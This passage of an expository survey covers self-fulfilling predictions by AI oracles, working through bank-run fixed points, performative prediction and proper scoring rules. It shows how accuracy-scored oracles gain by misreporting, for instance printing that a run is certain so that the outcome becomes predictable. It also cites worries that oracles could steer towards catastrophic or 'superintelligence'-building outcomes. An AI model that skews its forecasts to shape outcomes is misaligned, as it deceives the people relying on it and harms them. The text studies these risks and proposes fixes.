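For contrary depositors, f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, but these values don't determine what the depositors do if the paper prints 0.5. If f(p) = 1 − p, a report of 0.5 is accurate, although neither yes nor no would have been.

*Fixed points and free will*, a blog post, applies this to an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan says that if physics determined his actions, someone should be able to tell him whether he is about to raise his arm, but he could always do the opposite. The post accepts this for yes-or-no predictions. But if the forecaster may announce a probability, and the chance that Caplan raises his arm varies continuously with the announced probability, some announcement must be accurate. The post acknowledges that this result depends entirely on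 the assumption of continuity.

Someone determined to defeat the forecaster could therefore do so by reacting discontinuously. The post's author describes one such strategy in the comments. If the oracle gives either of two actions a probability of at least 75 per cent, the person chooses the other one, and if it gives both more than 25 per cent, the person always chooses the first. No announced probability is correct under this strategy, which is the central bank's rule with the jump at 0.75.

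People may not react so sharply to a threshold, since some will misread or misremember the number. Suppose the chance of a run is 1 for reports up to 0.49, falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.51, and stays at 0 above that. This reaction is continuous, and 0.5 is a fixed point. But if the paper prints 0.505, the chance of a run is only 0.25. An accurate report exists, but that doesn't help an oracle that is even slightly wrong about its readers.

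It is also unclear how informative a self-consistent prediction of 0.5 is. One commenter on the post argues that an oracle that announces even odds has no predictive power. The author replies that it does, because it correctly predicts a roughly even split over many trials, when the person could have chosen the same action every time. Both have a point, since the prediction gives the right frequency but doesn't help someone guess what will happen on a particular day.

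It also doesn't show what would have happened after a different report. If f(p) = 1 − p, the only accurate prediction is 0.5, and a run follows half the time. If the newspaper printed 1, there would be no run, so an editor who cared only about the bank would prefer that false report.

### The three fixed points of the bank run

The newspaper's reaction function, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, because the last term is zero there. They differ in what happens if the paper is slightly off. This depends on the slope of f, which is

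f′(p) = 1 − 1.5[(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)].

At each fixed point, two of the three products in the brackets are zero. At 0.1, for example, the slope is 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4.

| Fixed point | Slope | Chance of a run if the report is 0.01 too high | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.104 | Stable |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.612 | Unstable |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.906 | Stable |

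Suppose the paper publishes a forecast every week, each forecast is the chance of a run that the previous one produced, and depositors always react in the same way. If it starts at the baseline of 0.3, its next forecasts are 0.246, 0.195, 0.155, 0.127 and 0.112, approaching 0.1. Near 0.1, each forecast is about 0.4 times as far from that fixed point as the one before. Near 0.6, the distance from 0.6 instead grows by about 22 per cent a week. Forecasts that start at 0.59 fall towards 0.1, while those that start at 0.61 rise towards 0.9. So 0.6 is a tipping point, which this procedure never reaches unless it starts exactly there.

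Banach's condition fails here because the slope exceeds 1 in the middle of the range, peaking at about 1.245. This is typical when people copy each other. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, such as drivers trying to avoid traffic jams. In Palacio-Vera's model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. The main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility.

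Which forecasts are self-consistent can depend on how much readers believe the newspaper. Suppose they only half believe it, so that the chance of a run is halfway between the baseline of 0.3 and f(p). This halves every slope, and the steepest is now about 0.62. Since this is below 1, there is only one fixed point by Banach's theorem, at about 0.249. The forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 are no longer self-consistent, even though the bank itself hasn't changed.

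Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera objects that their forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so might never find the correct forecast. For instance, an oracle that understands the bank's finances perfectly could still publish a 0.249 chance of a run because it thinks readers will half believe the forecast. If they believe it completely, the chance is actually 0.198.

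A forecast that comes true may be poor evidence for the theory behind it. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an economist who uses a worthless theory to predict that a sound bank will collapse, and publishes the prediction. Customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. If publication was bound to cause the collapse whether or not the theory was true, the collapse is no evidence for the theory.

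When publication only changes the odds, it can weaken or strengthen the evidence. In another of Kopec's examples, three voters, A, B and C, each toss a coin to choose between two candidates, X and Y. An analyst hypothesises that A will vote for X and predicts that X will win. If the analyst stays silent, X wins with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X favours the hypothesis by 3 to 1. If announcing the prediction makes B vote for X, these probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and a win favours the hypothesis by only 2 to 1. Other reactions can raise the ratio to 4 to 1 or lower it to 3 to 4, in which case the predicted win counts against the hypothesis.

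### Stable and optimal predictions in machine learning

Machine learning researchers took up the problem much later, when Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues, including Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, founded the field of performative prediction with *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their framework covers any model whose use changes the data it is later tested on. For example, if a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic gets heavier. The framework is broader than the 1954 theory because the model makes separate predictions about many individuals and may be too simple to predict them perfectly even if its predictions stay private.

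A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using the first. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is evaluated on the data that results from its own use.

For an oracle with a strictly proper scoring rule, a report is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. If the published forecast of a run is p, the chance of a run is f(p). With that chance held constant, reporting f(p) gives the best expected score, so p is the best report only when p = f(p). The bank's fixed point at 0.6 is therefore performatively stable, even though it is unstable under repeated updating, which moves the forecast away from it.

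Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. This also makes stability easy to check by using a model, collecting the results, and seeing whether a different model would have fitted them better. Optimality is harder to check, because that requires knowing what would have happened under models nobody used. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that people who deploy models usually want an optimal one but often look for a stable one as a substitute.

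The standard way to find a stable model is to retrain a model repeatedly, each time on the data produced by its last version. Perdomo and his co-authors proved in 2020 that this converges to a unique stable model if the data do not change too much when the model changes and the loss function is well-behaved. For a single probability with the quadratic score, their condition reduces to Banach's, which requires f to have a Lipschitz constant below 1. Later work showed that a version of retraining converges under similar conditions even if the developer sees only one outcome before each update. But every update is a new public forecast, and each new forecast about a bank could cause a run. Developers can publish less often if they collect more outcomes between updates.

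Perdomo's 2025 paper drops the requirement that reactions be continuous and doesn't assume the forecaster knows the reaction function in advance. Before each forecast, one suitable algorithm adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from reports close to the candidate report. If events happened more often than predicted after low reports, and less often after high ones, it picks a report in between where the weighted errors cancel out. After n rounds, the final predictor uses one of the n earlier prediction rules, chosen at random. Its average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

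This method handles jumps by choosing between reports at random. Under the central bank's lending rule, the oracle could report 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half. A run would follow every report of 0.499 and no report of 0.5, so runs would follow about half of all reports, as forecast. Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly identical reports nearly alike, and this oracle would pass them. But the reaction jumps because the central bank treats 0.499 and 0.5 differently, so anyone who knew the lending rule could tell with certainty from the exact report whether there would be a run. The method therefore gives forecasts that are right on average, but not the single accurate report that was missing.

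A stable predictor can also be a very bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge on the one with the highest possible loss, once the model's effect on the data is counted. Perdomo's 2025 paper gives another, in which reporting a probability p makes the event's chance p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single report is a fixed point, but an oracle that randomly alternates between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, which is essentially the worst possible. If it always reported 0, the event would have a 1 per cent chance and the expected squared error would be 0.01. Always reporting 1 would give the same error but make the event 99 per cent likely, which would be harmful if the event were a bank run.

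## Why scoring for accuracy stops rewarding honesty

A self-consistent report is accurate but may not earn the highest score. In the bank example, none of the three fixed points is performatively optimal under either of the usual scoring rules, because another report has a higher expected score once we count its effect on the outcome.

### What an honest forecaster earns

Scoring for accuracy stops rewarding honesty because the honest forecaster's expected score, G(q), is convex for every strictly proper rule. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy gave a general version of this convexity result for finitely many outcomes in 1956.

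Under the quadratic rule, G is 1 for a certain event and 0.5 for a coin toss. An honest forecaster of eclipses will therefore outscore an honest forecaster of coin tosses, even if both know everything that can be known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) warns about this in weather forecasting, where some places and seasons are more predictable than others, so scores from different places don't measure skill alone. Unlike a weather forecaster, the newspaper's AI can make the outcome it forecasts more predictable, because its forecast affects what happens to the bank.

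For the quadratic rule, the expected score splits neatly into two parts:

S(p, f(p)) = G(f(p)) − 2(p − f(p))².

The first part depends only on how predictable the outcome is after publication. The second is a penalty for inaccuracy.

| Report p | Chance of a run f(p) | Predictability G(f(p)) | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
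| 0.3 | 0.246 | 0.629 | 0.006 | 0.623 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

A report of 1 gets the best score. The AI calculates that the chance of a run will be 0.946 but reports that a run is certain, because the exaggeration frightens a few more depositors and makes the run easier to predict. Even the inaccurate report of 0.3 scores better than the accurate report of 0.6.

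The penalty only weakly deters small exaggerations because it grows with the square of the error. If the AI moves its report from 0.9 to 0.91, the predictability part of its score rises by about 0.01, while the penalty is only about 0.00003, so the small exaggeration raises its total score.

The logarithmic rule is stricter at the extremes, so the AI will never report 1, which would risk an infinitely bad score. Its best report is about 0.97, which makes the true chance about 0.94. This has an expected score of −0.252, compared with −0.325 for an honest 0.9. The report puts the chance that the bank escapes a run at 2.7 per cent, less than half the true 6.3 per cent.

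### Why the best report is almost never a fixed point

Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in general. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function for which that probability is the only fixed point but some other report scores higher.

The construction starts with readers so obedient that the chance of the event always equals the report. Every report is then accurate, and the oracle prefers one with a high G. If the readers are slightly less obedient, so that the chance ends up a tenth of the way back from the report towards 0.6, then 0.6 is the only accurate report. But a report of 1 leads to a chance of 0.96 and an expected quadratic score of 0.92, while an honest 0.6 has an expected score of 0.52. A small change in how readers react changes expected scores only slightly, so the dishonest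 report still has the higher expected score.

They then ask how common this is. If the oracle raises its report slightly, its expected score changes at the rate

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

At a fixed point the first term is zero, which leaves G′(p)f′(p). Unless this is also zero, the oracle can do better by raising or lowering its report. So a fixed point between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if G or f is flat there. For the quadratic and logarithmic rules, G is flat only at 0.5. Where f is flat, readers don't react to small changes in the report.

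Either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is a random smooth curve whose height and slope at each point are spread out over a range of values, then there is zero probability that an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point. Their example of such a distribution is based on a Gaussian process, a standard way to generate random smooth curves.

But "almost never" is relative to that distribution, and it leaves out some ordinary cases. Forecasting an eclipse doesn't affect it, so f is exactly flat and honesty is optimal. The theorem also doesn't cover reports of exactly 0 or 1. If depositors always do what the paper predicts, a report of 1 is both accurate and optimal. The result is best read as applying to questions where readers react at least a little and no report makes the outcome certain.

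### How large the error can be

When the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the rate of change above must be zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

The error is therefore the oracle's influence, f′(p), multiplied by G′(p)/G″(p), a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. G′(p) is how much the oracle gains from a more extreme outcome, and G″(p) is how sharply the rule penalizes misreporting. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the error, because it scales G′(p) and G″(p) equally. If the oracle's best report is 0 or 1, the error can be smaller than the formula gives but not larger.

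Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version for any number of outcomes:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ × ‖g(p)‖ / γ.

Here p and f(p) are lists of probabilities, and the double bars on the left denote the straight-line distance between them. Df(p) describes how the outcome probabilities respond to small changes in the report, and its size is the largest such response in any direction. The gradient of G is g(p), and γ is the smallest curvature of G at p in any direction.

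For a yes-or-no question and the quadratic rule, the ratio is p − 0.5, so the error is the slope of f times the report's distance from even odds. Suppose that raising the report by ten percentage points raises the chance of the event by only two points, and that the only accurate report is 0.875. The best report is then 1, and the true chance is 0.9. The oracle claims to be certain of an event that has a one in ten chance of not happening, even though its influence is fairly weak.

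If readers tend to do the opposite of what they read, the oracle understates instead. Suppose that raising the report by ten percentage points lowers the chance by five, and that the fixed point is 0.6. The best report is then 0.575, which raises the chance to 0.6125. The lower report makes the event slightly more likely and therefore more predictable.

In simulations of yes-or-no questions with straight-line reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some cases reached the bound exactly for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, the quadratic rule allows errors of up to 25 percentage points. With steeper slopes the worst error shrinks, because the report must stay between 0 and 1 and the chance of the event follows it more closely. The logarithmic rule does better by this measure, since its ratio never exceeds about 0.22, compared with 0.5 for the quadratic rule.

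A bound on the error does not by itself limit how far the report is from a fixed point. If f has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, it has only one fixed point, and the report's distance from it is at most the error divided by 1 − L. This limit is weak when L is close to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper rule, the best report can then be almost as far from the fixed point as two reports can be from each other.

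A mirror image of their example shows what this could mean for a bank. Suppose that the chance of a run is 0.2 for any report up to 0.2, and that above this it rises by 0.97 points for every point added to the report. The only accurate report is 0.2, which has an expected score of 0.68 under the quadratic rule. But reporting that a run is certain raises the chance of a run to 0.976 and has an expected score of 0.952. Because that report is off by only 2.4 percentage points, an audit that compared forecasts with outcomes would find little wrong, even though the report turned a one in five chance of a run into a near certainty.

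### Better rules for yes-or-no questions

For two outcomes, it is possible to make the error as small as one likes. The trick is to choose a rule for which G′(p)/G″(p) is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential G, for which the ratio is 1/K, where K is a constant chosen in advance. In its simplest form the rule pays

- e^(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p) if there is a run, and
- e^(Kp) × (1/K − p) if there is not.

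This scoring rule is strictly proper, so it still rewards honesty when nobody reads the forecast. When people read it, the error is at most L/K. Anyone who can bound the oracle's influence can therefore choose K to keep the error below any positive level, without knowing f.

The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting becomes extremely uneven across different true chances. The last column of the table compares the penalty for a misreport when the true chance is 0.9 with the penalty for an equally large misreport when it is 0.1.

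| K | Best report for the bank | Chance of a run | Cost of an error at 0.9 relative to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.938 | about 3,000 times |
| 20 | 0.951 | 0.928 | about 9 million times |
| 100 | 0.915 | 0.909 | about 5.5 × 10³⁴ times |

With K at 10, the rule is no better for this bank than the logarithmic one. With K at 100, the AI is nearly honest, but errors about unlikely events have almost no effect on its score. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI trained this way might predict some probabilities much less accurately than others, and that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near a half. This rule also makes the AI prefer a high chance of a run to a low one, although swapping the roles of the two outcomes would reverse that preference.

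Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a cleverer rule couldn't avoid the uneven stakes. Any rule that keeps the error below ε for every reaction with Lipschitz constant L must reward accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others, and the minimum ratio grows exponentially as ε shrinks. This holds even for probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, not just for near-certain events. For L = 1, their formula gives a ratio over that range of at least 7 when ε is 0.01 and more than 10²⁰ when ε is 0.001. A modest improvement in accuracy might therefore be practical, but near-perfect honesty is not.

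Another possible fix is regularisation, which adds a term to the objective to make it better behaved. Perdomo and his co-authors used it to shrink a similar bound in their broader setting. It works less well for an oracle because the regularised scoring rule is no longer proper, so it fails to reward honesty even when the prediction can't affect the outcome, as with eclipses.

### Why three outcomes are harder

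Suppose the newspaper assigns probabilities to three outcomes: no run, a run that the central bank contains, and a collapse. The possible reports now form a triangle, and G is a curved surface above it. Each contour line of G connects reports that would earn the same expected score if they were honest.

An oracle can shift its report along a contour when there are three outcomes, but not when there are only two, because the reports then lie on a line with no contours to follow. In their proof, Oesterheld and colleagues consider readers who respond to this sideways shift by pushing the actual probabilities uphill, towards a higher G. The expected score of a report is the height, at the actual probabilities, of the flat plane that touches the surface at the report. Over a short stretch of contour this plane hardly tilts, so the uphill push raises the expected score by more than the sideways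 error lowers it.

A rule would need to punish sideways errors severely relative to its reward for an uphill push, at every point and in every direction. There is a proof that no proper rule can do this. For any limit L on the oracle's influence, however small, there is a level of error that no rule can prevent. When the influence is weak, that level is at least proportional to L.

The proof shows only that the unavoidable error is at least about 0.013 times L. If L is 0.1, that rules out guarantees tighter than about 0.0013. The quadratic rule's general bound for three outcomes is about 0.82 times L, over sixty times higher. The best achievable guarantee could be anywhere between these two bounds, so rules much better than the quadratic one may exist.

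### Simulated errors with five outcomes

To see what typical errors might look like, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random reaction functions for questions with five outcomes and calculated the best report for each under the quadratic rule. They stopped the 52 calculations that took more than two minutes, leaving 948.

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
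|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the report to the resulting probabilities | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from the report to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.1. An error of that size could easily change a decision about whether to lend to a bank.

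The error had a correlation of only 0.31 with the strength of the oracle's influence, and 0.41 with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal probability. The higher correlation fits the mechanism, because the quadratic rule pulls more strongly towards extreme probabilities when the probabilities are already lopsided. The general bound based on influence alone was loose, exceeding the actual error by 0.404 on average. A version that also uses the oracle's report exceeded it by only 0.064, but nobody can calculate it until the oracle has reported.

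I treat these figures as evidence that sizeable errors don't require a contrived reaction function, but not as estimates of how large real oracles' errors would be.

The simulated reactions are all linear, so they have no thresholds, panics or tipping points, and apart from degenerate cases each has a single fixed point. The random draw also gives the oracle an unusually large influence over outcomes. If it declares one outcome certain and then another, the two announcements lead to unrelated sets of probabilities, and it would be odd for readers to react that way. The calculations also assume that the oracle knows exactly how its readers will react and finds the report with the highest score. A real system might do neither, and some training methods don't reward attempts to do so.

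### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers have a version of this problem for beliefs instead of reports. Accuracy-first epistemology holds that accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs, and that rules of rationality matter because they help people be accurate. Epistemic decision theory makes this precise by treating sets of beliefs as options and measuring the value of each by its accuracy. In 2013 Hilary Greaves argued that such a theory recommends plainly irrational beliefs when beliefs affect the facts.

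In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein (2017) reply to Greaves and discuss her hardest case. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and if her confidence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. If Emily is certain of what she sees, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she convinces herself that there is no child, all ten will come out, and she can predict this perfectly.

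Measure her inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors of her eleven beliefs, and suppose that she matches her confidence about the ten children to their actual chances. Her expected total is then

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

Her total inaccuracy is 2.5 if she believes her eyes and 1 if she denies what she sees, so denial makes her more accurate overall. With this measure, denial is more accurate whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse. Konek and Levinstein note that other measures may give a different answer in this case, but that a similar case exists for each measure.

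An oracle that receives a single total score for many forecasts could have the same incentive. It might misreport a fact that its report can't change, such as whether a bank opened yesterday, if the false report made enough other events predictable. In the earlier examples, the oracle exaggerated only about the event in question.

The evidential version of the theory ranks beliefs by how accurate Emily should expect to be given that she has them, and the causal version ranks them by how accurate adopting them would make her. Both favour denial here, because her belief causes the children's behaviour and is also evidence of it. For the same reason, both imply that the newspaper's AI should print 1 under the quadratic rule.

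The two versions disagree when the report and the outcome are linked but neither causes the other. Suppose a few large depositors have studied the AI, and on Monday morning they work out what it will print at noon and decide whether to withdraw. Nobody else reads the paper. By noon, printing a high number can't cause a run, but it is still evidence that the large depositors have decided to leave. The evidential version counts this evidence and still favours the performatively optimal report. The causal version takes the depositors' decision as given, so the AI should print its estimate of the chance of a run. But its choice of report is evidence about that chance, so it will have reason to revise any report except a fixed point.

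Oesterheld and colleagues associate performatively optimal reports with evidential decision theory, and fixed points with a form of causal decision theory in which the forecaster keeps revising its choice until it is stable. The link between fixed points and causal decision theory holds only if the oracle believes it has no causal influence on the event. An oracle that knows people read its forecasts and act on them doesn't believe this, so making it a causal decision theorist wouldn't make it honest.

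Konek and Levinstein accept that denial would make Emily most accurate, but say that this doesn't make the resulting beliefs rational. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record, so we should judge them by how well they fit the world and give them no credit for changing it. By this standard, Emily should be certain that there is a child in front of her, whatever the summerhouse children do.

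This reply needs an extra principle, because under a strictly proper measure, anyone with coherent beliefs expects them to be more accurate than the alternatives. Once Emily has talked herself into denial, she might rate her own beliefs highest. Konek and Levinstein add the principle that someone who knows the objective chances must use them to estimate accuracy, even if their own confidence differs. They concede that this principle isn't fully general, because one could invent a case that rewards false beliefs about the chances themselves.

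In the newspaper example, the beliefs that pass their test are exactly the fixed points. An AI that was certain of a run but knew the chance was 0.946 would have to rate 0.946 as the more accurate belief. An AI with a belief of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would have no reason to prefer another. But publishing a forecast is an act, and the AI doesn't have to believe what it prints. It can believe 0.946, as the evidence requires, and still print 1 because the scoring rule rewards it more.

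## Choosing among several self-consistent predictions

An honest newspaper could print 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 as the probability that the bank will fail. The bank will probably survive if the paper prints 0.1 and probably fail if it prints 0.9, but both forecasts would be honest, so the paper has to choose between them on some other basis.

### What could make the choice

| Method of choosing among the accurate reports | Report for the bank |
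|---|---|
| Highest quadratic or logarithmic score | 0.1 or 0.9, tied |
| Highest score under the exponential rule | 0.9 |
| Repeated updating from the baseline of 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Repeated updating from a first guess of 0.61 | 0.9 |
| The wishes of someone who wants the bank to survive | 0.1 |
| Outside code that minimises predicted harm | 0.1, if a run counts as harm |

Suppose first that the AI picks whichever accurate report has the highest expected score. The fixed point 0.6 is a weighted average of the other two (0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.9). Because the honest score G curves upward, G(0.6) is below the same weighted average of G(0.1) and G(0.9), so at least one of those two fixed points scores higher than 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, a fixed point that is a mixture of other fixed points never scores best. For a yes-or-no question, this means the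 best-scoring fixed point is always either the lowest or the highest one.

A small change would break the tie between 0.1 and 0.9. If depositors were slightly jumpier and the higher fixed point were 0.91, its expected quadratic score would be 0.836, against 0.820 for 0.1, and the AI would predict the run. The score is higher for whichever accurate report leaves less doubt about the outcome. Rubi and Johannes think this could be very dangerous in a powerful oracle. They argue that life is chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence. Bringing about such a world would take far more influence than a newspaper has, but the oracle would have the same incentive to make the outcome more predictable.

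Repeated updating does not favor any fixed point in this way. The fixed point it reaches depends on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues think that an oracle built this way could be safer because it doesn't select a fixed point to serve a goal. But the fixed point it happens to reach can still be bad. If a newspaper launched its forecast during a scare, with a first estimate of 0.61, the forecast would gradually rise to 0.9 and then be accurate every week.

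The oracle could pick the accurate report that is best for people, but Rubi and Johannes object that this brings back the problem of specifying what people want, one of the problems oracles were supposed to avoid. This is harder than the bank example suggests, because almost everybody there would prefer 0.1, whereas a share-price forecast that pleases shareholders disappoints people who are waiting to buy.

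Another option is to have separate code, rather than the predictor, choose among the self-consistent predictions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose code that follows explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the fixed point with the lower predicted probability of harm. People still have to define harm, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Written criteria at least let outsiders see how the choice was made and argue about it.

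### What training for accuracy leaves open

A developer who trains an oracle only for accuracy may not know which of these methods it has learned. Rubi and Johannes describe several policies that would fit historical data equally well, as long as no past prediction affected its own outcome.

One of these policies accounts for the effects of its answer and aims for the most predictable fixed point. Another has an accurate model of the world, including the computer it runs on, but doesn't recognise that computer as itself. To forecast the bank run, it has to predict what the newspaper's AI will print, which means modelling a copy of itself that is modelling another copy, and so on. It may end up at a fixed point, but nobody knows in advance which one. Rubi and Johannes think this might be safer than deliberately selecting a fixed point, though still worrying.

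A third policy is to choose answers that make later questions easier. A hybrid policy would normally consider each question in isolation but use the effect on later questions to break ties. Training seems unlikely to produce this hybrid, but it could do harm in the bank example. Predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 score equally there, so the tie-break would decide between them, and it could favor the one that leads to the bank's failure because a bank that has already failed is very easy to forecast the next week.

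More data would not fully solve this. Adding thousands of forecasts that depositors did read could teach the oracle how depositors react, and penalising every gap between report and frequency could rule out exaggeration. But an oracle that always printed 0.1 and one that always printed 0.9 would both match the observed frequencies perfectly, so the penalty would not favour either.

### When the only accurate answer is a bad one

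Choosing among the accurate predictions helps only if at least one of them leads to a good outcome. In a 2019 post, *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong describes a donor who has written your cause a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. The donor asks you to predict the amount, then tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than your prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, which gets you nothing.

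If the donor instead gives a pound more than predicted, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Adding a penny or £100 would lead to the same result. The accurate prediction depends entirely on the feedback between prediction and donation, so the size of the original cheque makes no difference either.

Someone who wanted money would predict £2,000,000 to the perverse donor, receive £1,999,999 and be wrong by £1. Requiring an exact prediction would therefore lose them almost £2,000,000. Allowing an error of £1 doesn't help much either, because every prediction from £0 to £2,000,000 would then qualify.

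A commenter on the post objects that calling such predictions "arbitrarily bad" is uninformative, because anyone can invent a scenario as bad as they like. Armstrong replies that the example was meant to show how far a predictor that aims only at accuracy could move you in either direction. Both points are fair, since the example shows that accuracy alone doesn't limit how bad these cases can be, but not that they are common.

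The example also needs a very particular kind of reaction. The donor follows your prediction pound for pound, so the reaction has a slope of exactly 1. Suppose the donor moved only 99p for each pound that your prediction differed from £1,000,000, and then took off a pound. The only accurate prediction would be £999,900. In general, if f has a Lipschitz constant L below 1 and the baseline is a, the fixed point is no further from the baseline than

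|f(a) − a| / (1 − L).

So an accurate forecast can be far from the baseline only if publishing the baseline would itself change the outcome a lot, or if changing the forecast shifts the outcome by almost as much or more, as can happen with depositors in a bank run. Armstrong accepts that most real donations don't depend on predictions in this way, and expects that in practice self-confirming predictions will often be close to what would have happened anyway.

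He worries about one exception, a prediction that gives people a new idea. For example, the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year might ask an AI to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may assume that the AI has foreseen a disaster and close the company, which makes the answer correct. If the answer is $10 million, the owner may look for the one project that could earn that much, cancel everything else and put all the money into it.

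In Armstrong's strangest case, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Read as positions in the alphabet (19 is S, 21 is U, and so on), the digits spell "SUPERINT". The company takes this as a hint to build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly that profit. An AI could arrive at this number just by searching for an accurate prediction, without having a goal of building anything.

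Whether an oracle would find such answers depends on how many there are and how well it can search for them. The commenter doubts that a simple predictor could find them, since nothing in its past data would point to them. Armstrong fears that it would learn to find them gradually, starting with ordinary forecasts that shift behaviour a little.

### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig (2026) proposes giving the oracle no choice over its answer. The oracle reports a credal set, which is a set of probabilities such as "between 10 and 30 per cent", and a rule fixed in advance determines which set it reports. Heitzig argues that an oracle could learn to exploit any freedom in picking the answer.

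The reaction function now has to cover sets, so let f(C) be the chance of a run if the newspaper prints the set C. This is still a single probability, because the run has a definite chance once the paper is out. Printing a set with one member is the same as printing that number, and f(∅), the chance of a run if the answer is empty, is the baseline of 0.3.

The natural requirement that the resulting chance lie in the printed set, f(C) ∈ C, is too weak. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets it, so the oracle could print that set and give no useful information. The one-member sets {0.1}, {0.6} and {0.9} also meet it, so the oracle could still choose among the same three numbers as before.

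Heitzig therefore asks for strong self-consistency:

{f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C} = C.

Here C′ ranges over all subsets of C, including the empty set and C itself. The equation requires, first, that if the newspaper printed any subset of C, the resulting chance would lie in C. This is useful because a headline may quote only one end of a range. Second, every number in C must result from printing some subset of C, so the oracle can't add extra numbers to be safe.

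The set {0.1} now fails because the empty set is a subset of it, and the reaction to the empty set is 0.3, which {0.1} does not contain. The sets {0.6} and {0.9} fail for the same reason. Every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline, 0.3, and this breaks the symmetry between the three accurate numbers.

### Why there is always a smallest one

To find these sets, define an operator F that takes a set C and returns the reactions to all its parts:

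F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A set C is strongly self-consistent exactly when F(C) = C, so the problem is again to find a fixed point, this time of an operator on sets. One advantage of F over f is that F is always monotone. If C is contained in D, then every part of C is also a part of D, so F(C) is contained in F(D). This holds however people react, even if their behavior changes abruptly at thresholds or they do the opposite of what they read.

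The theorem by Knaster and Tarski needs nothing more than this, provided that the sets form a complete lattice. That means that any collection of them has a largest set contained in all of them and a smallest set that contains them all. The sets of probabilities between 0 and 1 do. The proof is short:

- Call a set closed off if F(C) is contained in C. There is at least one, since the set of all probabilities qualifies.
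- Let M be the intersection of all the closed-off sets. For each closed-off C, M is contained in C, so F(M) is contained in F(C) and therefore in C. Since F(M) is contained in every closed-off set, it is contained in M.
- Applying F to both sides shows that F(F(M)) is contained in F(M). So F(M) is itself closed off, which means that it contains M.

So F(M) = M. Every other fixed point of F is closed off and therefore contains M, which makes M the least fixed point. Heitzig wants the oracle to report M. If the forecast has no effect on the event, as with an eclipse, every reaction equals the baseline and M contains only that number, so the forecast would look the same as it does now.

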